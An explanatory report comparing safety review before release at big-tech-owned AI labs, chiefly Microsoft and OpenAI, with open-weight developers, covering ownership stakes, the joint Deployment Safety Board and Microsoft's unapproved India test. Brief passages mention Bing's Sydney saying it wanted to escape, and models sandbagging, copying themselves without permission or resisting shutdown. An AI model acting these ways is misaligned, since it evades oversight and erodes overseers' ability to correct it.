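# Big-tech ownership of AI labs and safety checks before release, compared with open-source developers

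## Who owns whom, and what a safety guardrail is

Some of the best-known AI labs are wholly or partly owned by large technology companies. Google owns DeepMind, a research lab founded in London, and Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both labs keep their strongest models on company servers and let people use them over the internet. Other developers publish models as files that anyone can download, run and alter. Stability AI, a London startup, became famous in 2022 for releasing the image generator Stable Diffusion this way. Before any release, a developer can test, restrict, delay or shelve the model, and developers vary a good deal in how much of this they do.

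A large corporate owner might make a lab more cautious than an independent developer that publishes its models, because a big company has more to lose in reputation and in court. But an owner also wants a return on its money, which could make the lab less cautious.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and owns all of it. Microsoft has never held a majority of OpenAI, though the question often assumes that it owns OpenAI in the same way. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27%, according to OpenAI (2025); without dilution from the new shares issued in recent funding rounds, it would have held 32.5%. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, puts the stake at about 25% at the end of June 2026. By September it was 24%, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reading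 of the next quarterly filing. Microsoft attributes the fall up to June to the reorganisation and OpenAI's fundraising, but gave no reason for the fall from 25% to 24%.

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. At the reorganisation, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business, slightly less than Microsoft. But it appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that follows the restructuring, reads the terms as giving the Foundation the sole right to hire directors but not the sole right to fire them, so someone else (presumably the shareholders, voting together) could also remove a director. The two boards also have nearly the same members, who "largely defer" to the chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Transformer's *What you need to know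 about the OpenAI restructure*. It is therefore fair to doubt how independent the Foundation is of OpenAI's management, but this does not mean that Microsoft controls OpenAI.

Two more developers matter for the comparison. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, trains its models in-house, and Mistral AI is a French startup that publishes many of its own. As of December 2026, control of the five looks like this:

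| Developer | Who is in control | Largest known stakes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, through its right to appoint the board | Microsoft about 24% (September 2026); the Foundation 26% (October 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent company | Alphabet 100% |
| Stability AI | Private investors, with no known majority holder | No public breakdown |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, through shares with extra votes | Zuckerberg about 61% of the votes (2025) |
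| Mistral AI | Founders and private investors, with no known majority holder | ASML, a Dutch maker of chip machinery, about 11% (September 2025) |

Startups can sell new shares without publishing who owns how much, so the ownership of Stability AI and Mistral is the least certain of the five.

### Shares, contracts and computing power

A technology company can influence a lab without owning it, and it helps to keep apart the different ways of doing so.

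Shares bring votes and a claim on profits. Alphabet owns all of DeepMind, so it can change the lab's leadership, set its budget or hold back a product without any outside shareholder's agreement. A quarter of the shares gives much less control. A company normally has to include the finances of a business it controls in its own accounts, but Microsoft does not do this with OpenAI. It uses the equity method, the usual treatment for a stake that carries influence without control. Technology companies also hold such stakes in more than one lab. In its results for the quarter to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on an investment in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is one of OpenAI's main rivals.

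On paper, OpenAI's shareholders have even less say over safety. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, whose office negotiated with OpenAI over the reorganisation, announced that the Group's directors must not consider shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues, Transformer reported. It is unclear how anyone would enforce a rule about what directors consider.

Contracts can give a company rights that the size of its stake would not suggest. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though OpenAI (2026) announced in April that the licence would no longer be exclusive. Such a licence matters for safety because the holder can build the model into its own products and must then decide for itself whether to release them. A contract can also set up a joint review, such as the Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft and OpenAI created in 2021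 to review models before release. It can also restrict whether a lab may publish a model for download or only host it. OpenAI said the October 2025 deal newly allows it to publish models that meet certain capability criteria, which it did not specify. It had already published two downloadable models that August, so either the earlier rule had exceptions or Microsoft agreed to waive it.

Revenue rights are contractual too. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its sales, reportedly 20%, though neither company has confirmed the figure. This share and OpenAI's other payments, mainly for cloud services, brought Microsoft $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, almost twice the $13.0 billion it has committed to the investment in total. In the next quarter, Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11% of its revenue. Bishop (2026) notes in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that this was more than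 Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences on PCs and Surface devices. Because this income rises as people use OpenAI's models more, Microsoft has a reason to want those models on the market, but the revenue rights give it no vote on whether a given model is safe to release.

Most of that money is probably payment for computing power. Microsoft does not publish the split, but it received only $865.8 million net from the revenue share in the first nine months of 2025, according to leaked documents reported in Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. The figures cover different periods and OpenAI has grown since, so the comparison is rough at best.

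Companies that supply computing power have influence over AI labs because labs need data centres to train models and serve them to users. The 2019 deal allowed OpenAI to run only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and relations grew tense as OpenAI came to need more computing power than Microsoft could supply. OpenAI has since turned to Oracle, CoreWeave and Google as well, and since April 2026 it has been free to offer all its products on any cloud, but it still depends on Microsoft. Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business* reports, citing a document seen by CNBC, that OpenAI told prospective investors in March 2026 that Microsoft was responsible for "a substantial portion of our financing and compute". An OpenAI spokesperson called the statement standard legal language that had been in place for years.

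A supplier that ran short of computing capacity could delay a launch, but not because it had judged the model unsafe. OpenAI's two public summaries of the deal list no right for Microsoft to withhold computing because it thinks a model is dangerous. Microsoft now also depends on OpenAI. Infobae reports that OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for past business at the end of September, which gives Microsoft its own reasons to want OpenAI to keep selling.

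### Hosted, open-weight and open-source models

Whoever owns the lab, someone has to decide in what form to release the model. A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its task well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and, with some further training, change how it behaves.

A hosted model's weights stay on the servers of the developer or a licensed company. Users send requests to those servers and get back only the model's answers. ChatGPT works this way, and so do the OpenAI models that Microsoft offers through Azure. If something goes wrong, the host can change the model or switch it off for everyone.

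An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer may well run a hosted version too, but it cannot recall the copies other people hold.

People often call such models "open source", but the term has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build something similar. It also requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose. Many models that people call open source fail on the last requirement alone. Stability AI's most capable models, for example, come under an "ethical use license" that prohibits unlawful or exploitative uses, according to *Stable Safety*, the company's page on its safeguards. That condition may be sensible, but a model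 that carries it is open-weight rather than open source in the strict sense.

### Guardrails, in the order a model meets them

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop a model from causing harm. Some guardrails act on the model, and others act on the people who use it.

1. Training-data filtering takes harmful material out before the model can learn from it. Stability AI removes unsafe images from the data for the versions of Stable Diffusion that it develops alone, so that the model has less to draw on when someone asks for such a picture.
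2. Safety training comes once the model has its general abilities. The developer trains it further on examples or ratings of good and bad answers, until it tends to refuse, say, a request for help with a weapon.
3. Pre-deployment evaluation means testing for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before outsiders can use the model. Testers might measure how far it helps with a cyberattack, or try to talk it out of its refusals.
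4. Filters on requests and outputs are separate programs that run alongside the model. One screens what the user sends and another what the model produces, and either can block the exchange.
5. Account checks and monitoring are aimed at users. The host can verify who a customer is, look for patterns of misuse across many requests, and warn or suspend an account.
6. Licence terms set out what users may not do with the model. They prevent nothing physically, but they give the developer grounds to sue or to cut someone off.

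Evaluation differs from the other guardrails because a test doesn't stop anything by itself. It matters only if someone with the authority to hold back the release sees the result and is willing to act on it. An owner could most plausibly make a difference here, for better or worse, because it may be able to insist on the test or overrule the people who ran it.

Filters and account checks are limited in a different way, because they need a server between the user and the model. Stability AI screens prompts and outputs in its own hosted applications, but not when someone runs a downloaded copy at home. So the same weights can come with more or fewer guardrails depending on how someone accesses them.

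### Ownership and openness are different variables

Whether a big technology company controls an AI developer is a separate question from whether the developer publishes its model weights. The two are easy to confuse because they match in the best-known cases. Google, which is enormous, hosts its Gemini models, while Stability AI, which is small, released the weights of Stable Diffusion. But Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, and Meta did the same with its Llama series. Anthropic has no controlling technology company and keeps the weights of Claude private.

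| | Hosted only | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| A large technology company owns the developer, or is the developer | Google DeepMind's Gemini | Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen |
| No technology company controls the developer | Anthropic's Claude, the main models behind ChatGPT | Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, Mistral 7B |

The cells list models rather than companies because one company can release both open-weight and hosted models. Google publishes a family of smaller open-weight models called Gemma, and Alibaba has kept some of its strongest Qwen models available only as hosted services.

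Google and Stability AI differ in both ownership and openness, so if Google turns out to be more careful, nobody can tell from that comparison which difference was responsible. Comparing Gemini with Llama is a better test of openness, because each comes from a very large company. Comparing Gemini with Claude is a better test of ownership, because both are hosted. Both comparisons are still imperfect, because the companies also differ in their founders' beliefs and their models' capabilities. Anthropic has also taken money from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, although none of them controls it.

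OpenAI is harder to classify than its table entry suggests. No technology company controls it, but Microsoft has a quarter of its shares, a licence to its models and a huge contract to supply its computing. If corporate influence makes a lab more careful, there should be some sign of that in how Microsoft has used those rights.

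## Microsoft's rights over OpenAI and their joint safety review

OpenAI's public summaries of its deals with Microsoft don't list a right for Microsoft to stop the release of a model it thinks unsafe. Microsoft has had a licence to release OpenAI's models itself, a share in a joint safety board and, until recently, considerable influence over where OpenAI could sell. The best-documented safety dispute between the two companies began in 2022, when Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India before the joint board had approved it.

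### The 2019 investment and the power to block mergers

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic, had a ranked list of safety demands for the deal. His top demand was a "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter. According to Tech Brew's account of Amodei's notes, the clause would require OpenAI to stop competing and give its resources to a rival if that rival came closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely. AGI has no settled definition, but it roughly means a program that can do anything a human can.

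According to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026, Altman agreed to Amodei's demand. But as the deal was closing in June, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and made a colleague confirm it. Altman does not remember this exchange. The blog thezvi quotes the main passages of the investigation in *OpenAI #16*.

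A right to block mergers affects whether OpenAI could stop competing if a safer developer were ahead. That is a bigger decision than when to release a particular model or what tests it must pass, and the right gives no power over either of those. Microsoft would have had an obvious financial reason to block a merger, but the eighty per cent figure seems too high, because OpenAI could have stopped competing and helped a rival without merging with it. OpenAI's announcements of the 2025 and 2026 terms do not mention the merger right, but they cover only the main points, so it is unclear whether the right survived.

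### The licence

In 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time, and later deals extended its rights to newer models. The licence has affected releases more than Microsoft's shares in OpenAI have, because it lets Microsoft launch the models itself. Lokmat Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that by 2023 only a few teams inside Microsoft had OpenAI's code and weights.

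OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023. Minutes later, Microsoft confirmed that its new Bing search engine had been running an early version of the model for five weeks, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023). Some of the public had therefore used GPT-4 through Microsoft before OpenAI announced it, so Microsoft had real power to release the model early.

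For years, Azure was the only outside cloud that could offer OpenAI's API, which lets other companies build software that sends requests to its models. If Microsoft had refused to host a model, many business customers might have had to wait for it. But the reporting on India and on Bing describes Microsoft going ahead early rather than holding a model back.

### The October 2025 terms

The agreement that gave Microsoft its 27% stake also extended its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. For the first time, these rights covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", in OpenAI's words. OpenAI did not explain what the guardrails would be or who would judge them. They seem to limit what Microsoft may do with the most powerful models. That would mean the lab is restraining its investor, whereas one would expect the investor to restrain the lab if corporate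 ownership were the source of caution.

The same agreement created an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The panel's role was mainly about money and property, because verification would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had one to dispute it, and the panel took the decision away from both. OpenAI announced no role for the panel in deciding whether an AGI system was safe to release.

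Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods behind its models, until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI's definition of research includes models intended only for internal use. Microsoft may therefore have rights to some systems that OpenAI has never released, although OpenAI does not say that Microsoft could sell them.

Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, which made it easier for OpenAI to use other suppliers if Microsoft could not or would not meet its needs. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, but this commitment gives Microsoft no say over safety tests.

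### The April 2026 amendment

The amendment of 27 April 2026, which ended the licence's exclusivity, also removed many of the terms that had depended on AGI. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, regardless of its technological progress, up to an undisclosed total cap. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, interprets this as the end of the AGI clause. The panel might still matter for the research rights, but in April OpenAI did not mention it or repeat the phrase about safety guardrails.

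None of the financial terms lets Microsoft delay a release. The cap on the revenue share may slightly weaken Microsoft's interest in fast releases, because it will earn nothing more from that arrangement once OpenAI has paid the full amount. Microsoft would still gain from further sales through its stake in OpenAI and its cloud business.

OpenAI must launch new products on Azure before any other cloud unless Microsoft, in OpenAI's words, "cannot and chooses not to" provide what they need. Foley takes this to mean that Microsoft is unable or unwilling, so OpenAI could launch on another cloud if Microsoft refused on safety grounds. Taken literally, the exception requires both conditions, so Microsoft might delay a launch if it were able but unwilling to provide what the product needs. Foley's reading seems more likely because the same amendment lets OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud.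 If that reading is right, Microsoft gave up the closest thing it had to a veto.

### How the Deployment Safety Board works

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) is the arrangement that Microsoft and OpenAI designed specifically for safety. Microsoft (2023) described it in a statement on its AI safety policies, dated 26 October 2023 and prepared for a British government summit. The process has five steps.

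1. Microsoft and OpenAI agree on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger a review. Microsoft did not publish them.
2. A model that reaches a threshold must go through review before its first release, or before "downstream deployment", which would include Microsoft building it into a product.
3. Teams prepare detailed documents for the board, drawing on Microsoft's internal AI standard and OpenAI's experience. These record how the companies have identified, measured and reduced the risks. They cover adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and outside evaluations where the companies think them appropriate.
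4. The joint board reviews the model. Part of its job is to find out what the model can do, and the wider focus is on safety and on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend.
5. Microsoft then runs a review of its own. This one looks at the finished product, where Microsoft can add filters and other safeguards and check that they work before release.

The fifth step gives Microsoft clear power over its own products, regardless of OpenAI's view. Microsoft also has a Responsible AI Council for difficult decisions, which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, chair jointly.

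The strength of the fourth step is much less clear. In describing the board, Microsoft did not name its members or say how many each company appoints or what happens if they disagree. The board may let either company block a release, or it may only give advice. Inside OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, has the power to halt a release, at least on paper, according to Not For Private Gain.

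Microsoft said that the joint board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Some evidence suggests that approval was not automatic. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. It is unclear from the summary whether the joint board had rejected the other two or had not yet reviewed them.

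Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, told the New York Times in June 2024 that the company's safety procedures, including the DSB, rarely seemed to slow anything down. The NZ Herald also carried the article. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can go ahead with a release even if the board hasn't approved it.

It is unclear whether the DSB still meets. In 2023 Microsoft expected the process to change over time, and OpenAI did not mention the board in its October 2025 or April 2026 announcements. Both announcements are short, so the omission does not mean the board has closed, but neither company promised in them to keep it going.

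### The India test

Microsoft had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020. A spokesperson told Semafor in February 2023 that the tests had used "earlier models". By November 2022 the chatbot being tested there was code-named Sidney, or Sydney, and users were already complaining about its behaviour, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*.

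Kokotajlo told the New York Times in 2024 that some OpenAI employees believed this version of Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard from colleagues that Microsoft did not get the DSB's approval before the test. The DSB found out through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more widely.

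Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied it and said the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. Microsoft then reversed its denial about the tests, as two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan, noted in a letter to Altman later in 2024.

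Shaw's mention of a predecessor is puzzling because Microsoft had said in 2023 that the two companies set up the DSB's processes in 2021 and had used them to review GPT-4. The body may have changed its name or form. The earlier statement to Semafor could have been true, because Microsoft might have used older models in India from 2020 and switched to GPT-4 in 2022, but the statement didn't mention any switch.

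Accounts of who at OpenAI knew about the test involve two different boards. Kokotajlo was talking about the DSB, the joint body that should have approved the test. The New Yorker's story is about OpenAI's board of directors. As Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, was leaving a meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, said that "it just was kind of completely ignored". Hagey also reports that Altman failed to tell the directors.

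Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reports instead that OpenAI advised against the test, Microsoft went ahead anyway, and OpenAI's leadership did not know at the time. This is consistent only if the OpenAI staff who gave the advice did not tell their leadership about the plan. Madhyamam also places Microsoft's admission after the New Yorker's article, although Warren and Trahan had recorded it almost two years earlier. The original accounts are more reliable. They suggest that Altman knew by the time of the directors' meeting, but they do not establish whether he knew before the test began.

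The test probably did little harm. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee at OpenAI, conceded in testimony in May 2026 that the model posed no great risk. The blogger behind thezvi thinks the test had a lasting effect because text about Sydney entered later models' training data. But the much more famous launch of February 2023 surely contributed more of that text.

The bigger worry is the procedure. Microsoft helped design a review, skipped it, and apparently faced no penalty, and the same could have happened with a more dangerous model. The episode also counts against the idea that a big company's reputation makes it careful, since Microsoft had far more to lose than OpenAI in 2022, yet Microsoft was the one that went ahead without approval.

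### Bing's chatbot, February 2023

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot as a limited preview in February 2023. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building a search chatbot on the unreleased GPT-4, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

Within days, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a long conversation with the chatbot. It called itself Sydney, wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine, and said it loved him, as Fortune (2023) recounts. Mollman (2023) reported in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft* that both companies hurried to reassure the public. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five turns because the strangest replies came late in long exchanges.

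Microsoft said in its 2023 statement that it had done extensive adversarial testing of the model with OpenAI. Its own experts had then tried over many rounds to break the product, and other testers had used it as ordinary people would. Microsoft also listed filters on the output, hidden instructions to guide the chatbot, links to sources, and a gradual release so that it could fix problems before most people had access. If Shaw is right, a joint review also approved the launch, so at least some people at OpenAI agreed to it despite the reported warning.

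Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended the general approach at the time, telling Axios, "You have to get it out and test it with people" (quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*). He was partly right, because testers may not think to talk to a search engine about its feelings for two hours. But a staged release helps only if someone acts on the problems found in its early stages, and users in Microsoft's earlier public test in India had complained about similar behaviour months before. Microsoft acted quickly in February, after the complaints appeared on the front page of the New York Times.

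### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 16 November 2023, OpenAI's directors voted to dismiss Altman. Fortune (2023) called the decision a "deeply unwelcome surprise" for Microsoft, which had recently invested $10 billion in the company. So Microsoft's investment had not given it a vote on who ran OpenAI, and it seems to have had little warning.

At the time, the directors said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Toner later said, in an interview reported by Silicon UK, that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes "on multiple occasions". *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes concerns over AI safety as the rationale offered. That is partly right, but some complaints were about other things, such as Altman's undisclosed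 ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. All of them were about whether the directors could trust what their chief executive told them, which they needed to do to oversee the company.

The directors reversed their decision within days. At one meeting, executives gave them 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft made the threat credible by offering jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. With the employees, the computing power and a licence to the models, Microsoft could have rebuilt much of OpenAI in-house.

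It is hard to say how much Microsoft contributed to the reversal. The staff might have revolted anyway, and the directors weakened their position by refusing to explain themselves. But Microsoft could influence the outcome without a board seat because it could offer the staff jobs, and the directors could offer them nothing comparable.

Microsoft's formal position hardly changed. Fortune reported some speculation that Microsoft would demand a board seat, as well as The Information's view that keeping investors off the board would signal that safety came before revenue. OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat, which Microsoft gave up in July 2024. The change of directors probably mattered more for safety. Toner and McCauley left, and Campbell later testified that their replacements did not have "the same kind of safety experience".

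### The evidence in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued it in 2024 for abandoning its charitable purpose. He also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. Several former insiders testified under oath at the trial in the spring of 2026.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the testimony most relevant to the DSB. According to AI Directory, a small website, she testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go through the board, and that this was false. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* supports the general picture, reporting her testimony that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive.

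Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made what looks like the same allegation about the model GPT-4 Turbo: that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely said that none was required. Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. Schizer was assuming the allegation was true, not confirming it, and Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour.

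If Murati's account is accurate, both companies tried to bypass the joint board. Microsoft tested a model without the board's approval in 2022, and Altman later tried to release one without its review. It is therefore hard to say that either company was more careful than the other.

McCauley and Campbell spoke more about how OpenAI had changed. McCauley said the nonprofit had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that this depended on its leaders keeping the directors informed. Campbell had watched the company shift its focus from research towards products, and had left after learning that OpenAI would dissolve its AGI preparation team. Under cross-examination, Campbell accepted that commercial AI products needed huge amounts of computing power, of the kind Microsoft supplied, but said OpenAI's mission did not necessarily require it.

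The court dismissed Musk's claims, including the one against Microsoft, because he had sued too late, and did not rule on their merits. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that an advisory jury deliberated for two hours on 18 May 2026 before finding that he had missed the three-year limit, and the judge agreed. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The testimony was given under oath, which makes it stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation, but the verdict neither confirms it nor clears OpenAI and Microsoft of the safety allegations.

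### Microsoft's rules for its own models

Microsoft also trains its own models, and since October 2025 its agreement with OpenAI has allowed it to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The terms limited the computing power Microsoft could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology before anyone had declared AGI. OpenAI said these limits were far above what the leading models required at the time, so they are unlikely to have restricted Microsoft at first.

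Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, sets out how the company decides whether one of its most capable models is safe enough to release. It covers advanced autonomy and the ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its 2023 statement, Microsoft had promised to arrange for independent experts to test new and highly capable models that it trained itself. They would check for dangerous abilities before release, including in biology and cybersecurity. Microsoft also supported a licensing system under which governments would oversee the most capable models.

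In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that covers how a model should behave, not when to release it. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure, according to Hindustan Times' *Never resist correction, shutdown* (2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that a model should fail at a task rather than get round the rules, and that Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training. For now the draft states how Microsoft wants its models to behave, and finding out whether they comply will require tests on finished models.

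Sarah Bird, Microsoft's chief product officer for responsible AI, told Mint in June 2026 that the company had made its internal AI policies "more high-level" so that engineering teams could innovate within regulations (*Microsoft says regulatory oversight of AI essential*). This could be sensible, since detailed rules go out of date quickly in this field, but it could also leave more safety decisions to the teams that want to ship the product.

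Microsoft and OpenAI were both supposed to review the evidence before OpenAI's models were released, though each sometimes bypassed the other. But the DSB gives OpenAI no announced role for models that Microsoft trains itself, and Microsoft's executives make the final decision on those.

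## How OpenAI decides whether to release a model

OpenAI also runs a release review separate from its joint board with Microsoft. Staff test a new model for a few very dangerous abilities, an internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release the model. A committee of the nonprofit's board can still stop the release. Microsoft has no announced role in any of these steps.

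OpenAI's rules for releasing a model are in its Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023. According to Constantin (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 after the Hugging Face breach, but the April 2025 version appears to be the latest published. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said then that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of those practices.

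### The abilities that count

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Nothing Bing's chatbot did in February 2023 came close to that threshold. OpenAI handles lesser harms through other policies.

OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if it can measure the ability and sees a plausible way the ability could lead to severe harm. The harm must also be immediate or irreversible, and it must be something people could not have caused with the tools of about 2021. Three abilities currently qualify, each with two capability thresholds.

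| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |
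| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for instance by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

If a model reaches the High level in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access to it, and strong security to stop anyone from stealing it. If a model reaches High only in self-improvement, OpenAI needs only the security. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that are good enough for that level.

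Persuasion was on the list until 2025, when OpenAI began handling it under its ordinary usage rules. OpenAI also studies some dangers without setting thresholds, such as models copying themselves without permission or deliberately doing badly on tests (known as sandbagging).

The review covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and any agent that is a big advance, even if only OpenAI's own staff will use it. It also covers changes that make earlier tests out of date, such as publishing a model's weights. Minor updates are exempt unless they turn out to be much more capable than expected.

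### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI begins with automated tests and sets a score in advance for each one that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. To measure the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use a version that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available. OpenAI still treats the result as a minimum, because users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities.

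The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. OpenAI promises outside testing only when it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and when suitable testers are available.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards. They list the ways the release could lead to severe harm, match each to a safeguard, give evidence of how well the safeguard works, and estimate the risk that remains. SAG then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes changes. It also considers the danger that other companies' models already pose. In some circumstances, OpenAI can relax its requirements because of a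 rival's release.

SAG's recommendations go to OpenAI's leadership, which can approve or reject them.

### What the board's committee can stop

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees OpenAI's decisions about releasing models. OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024 and said the following February that it can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved (OpenAI, 2025). Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. According to The Decoder, the other members when it became a board oversight committee were Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer.

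OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation gave the committee's powers a firmer basis. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, and it made promises to both. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must also give the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The rule against considering shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions also applies to committee members.

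Delaware obtained similar promises. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that, within a year of the reorganisation, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) lists the power to halt a release among the concessions that the two attorneys general won.

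These promises are harder for OpenAI to abandon than the Preparedness Framework, which it can rewrite at any time. Both sides must consent to end the California agreement, a San Francisco court hears any disputes, and the nonprofit must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

The committee can't act on what it doesn't know about, and OpenAI's directors reportedly heard about Microsoft's India test only from an employee. The California agreement addresses this by letting the committee's chair attend every meeting of the company's board and receive everything the board receives. There is no publicly known case of the committee overruling OpenAI's leadership, so it is hard to say how it would use its power in a dispute.

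### GPT-6 Astra, from first warning to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful example because it was the first model OpenAI rated Critical in any category. By early August, Astra had done well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and promised to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

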